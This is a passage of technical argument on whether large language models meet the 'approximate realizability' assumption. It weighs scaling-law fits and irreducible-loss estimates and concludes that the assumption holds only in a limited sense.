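There is a reasonable case that large language models satisfy approximate realizability. Under the refitted law, a dense model with 285 billion parameters is within 0.05 nats of the floor, less than 3% of its total loss, and each doubling of the parameters removes 21% of the remaining gap. Better optimizers and distillation have repeatedly improved models of a fixed size, so the best members of these classes are probably closer to the floor than the law predicts. The prediction bound for Bayesian learners also requires only a good hypothesis, not a true one. A theorem whose conclusion degrades in proportion to ε may therefore well be informative about large language models.

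However, every figure in that case is a distance from E, and the uncertainty about E is larger than the tolerance. With Sardana and colleagues' constants, no network that anyone could build would come within 0.05 nats of E. Some texts also have low entropy, but no network of practical size can predict them well. For example, if a document contains a program followed by its output after a billion steps, the context determines the output, but a transformer performs only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Such texts are rare and hardly affect the average loss, so a low average doesn't establish whether approximate realizability holds for uses that depend on them.

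The phrase "approximately realizable" is therefore defensible for large networks in a limited sense. If the fits to DeepMind's runs are about right, these networks come within roughly a tenth of a nat per token of what much larger networks of the same kind would achieve on similar text. Nobody knows how close these networks come to the true distribution of text. Neither distance justifies applying a theorem that assumes the true distribution has positive prior probability or that the total error stays finite.
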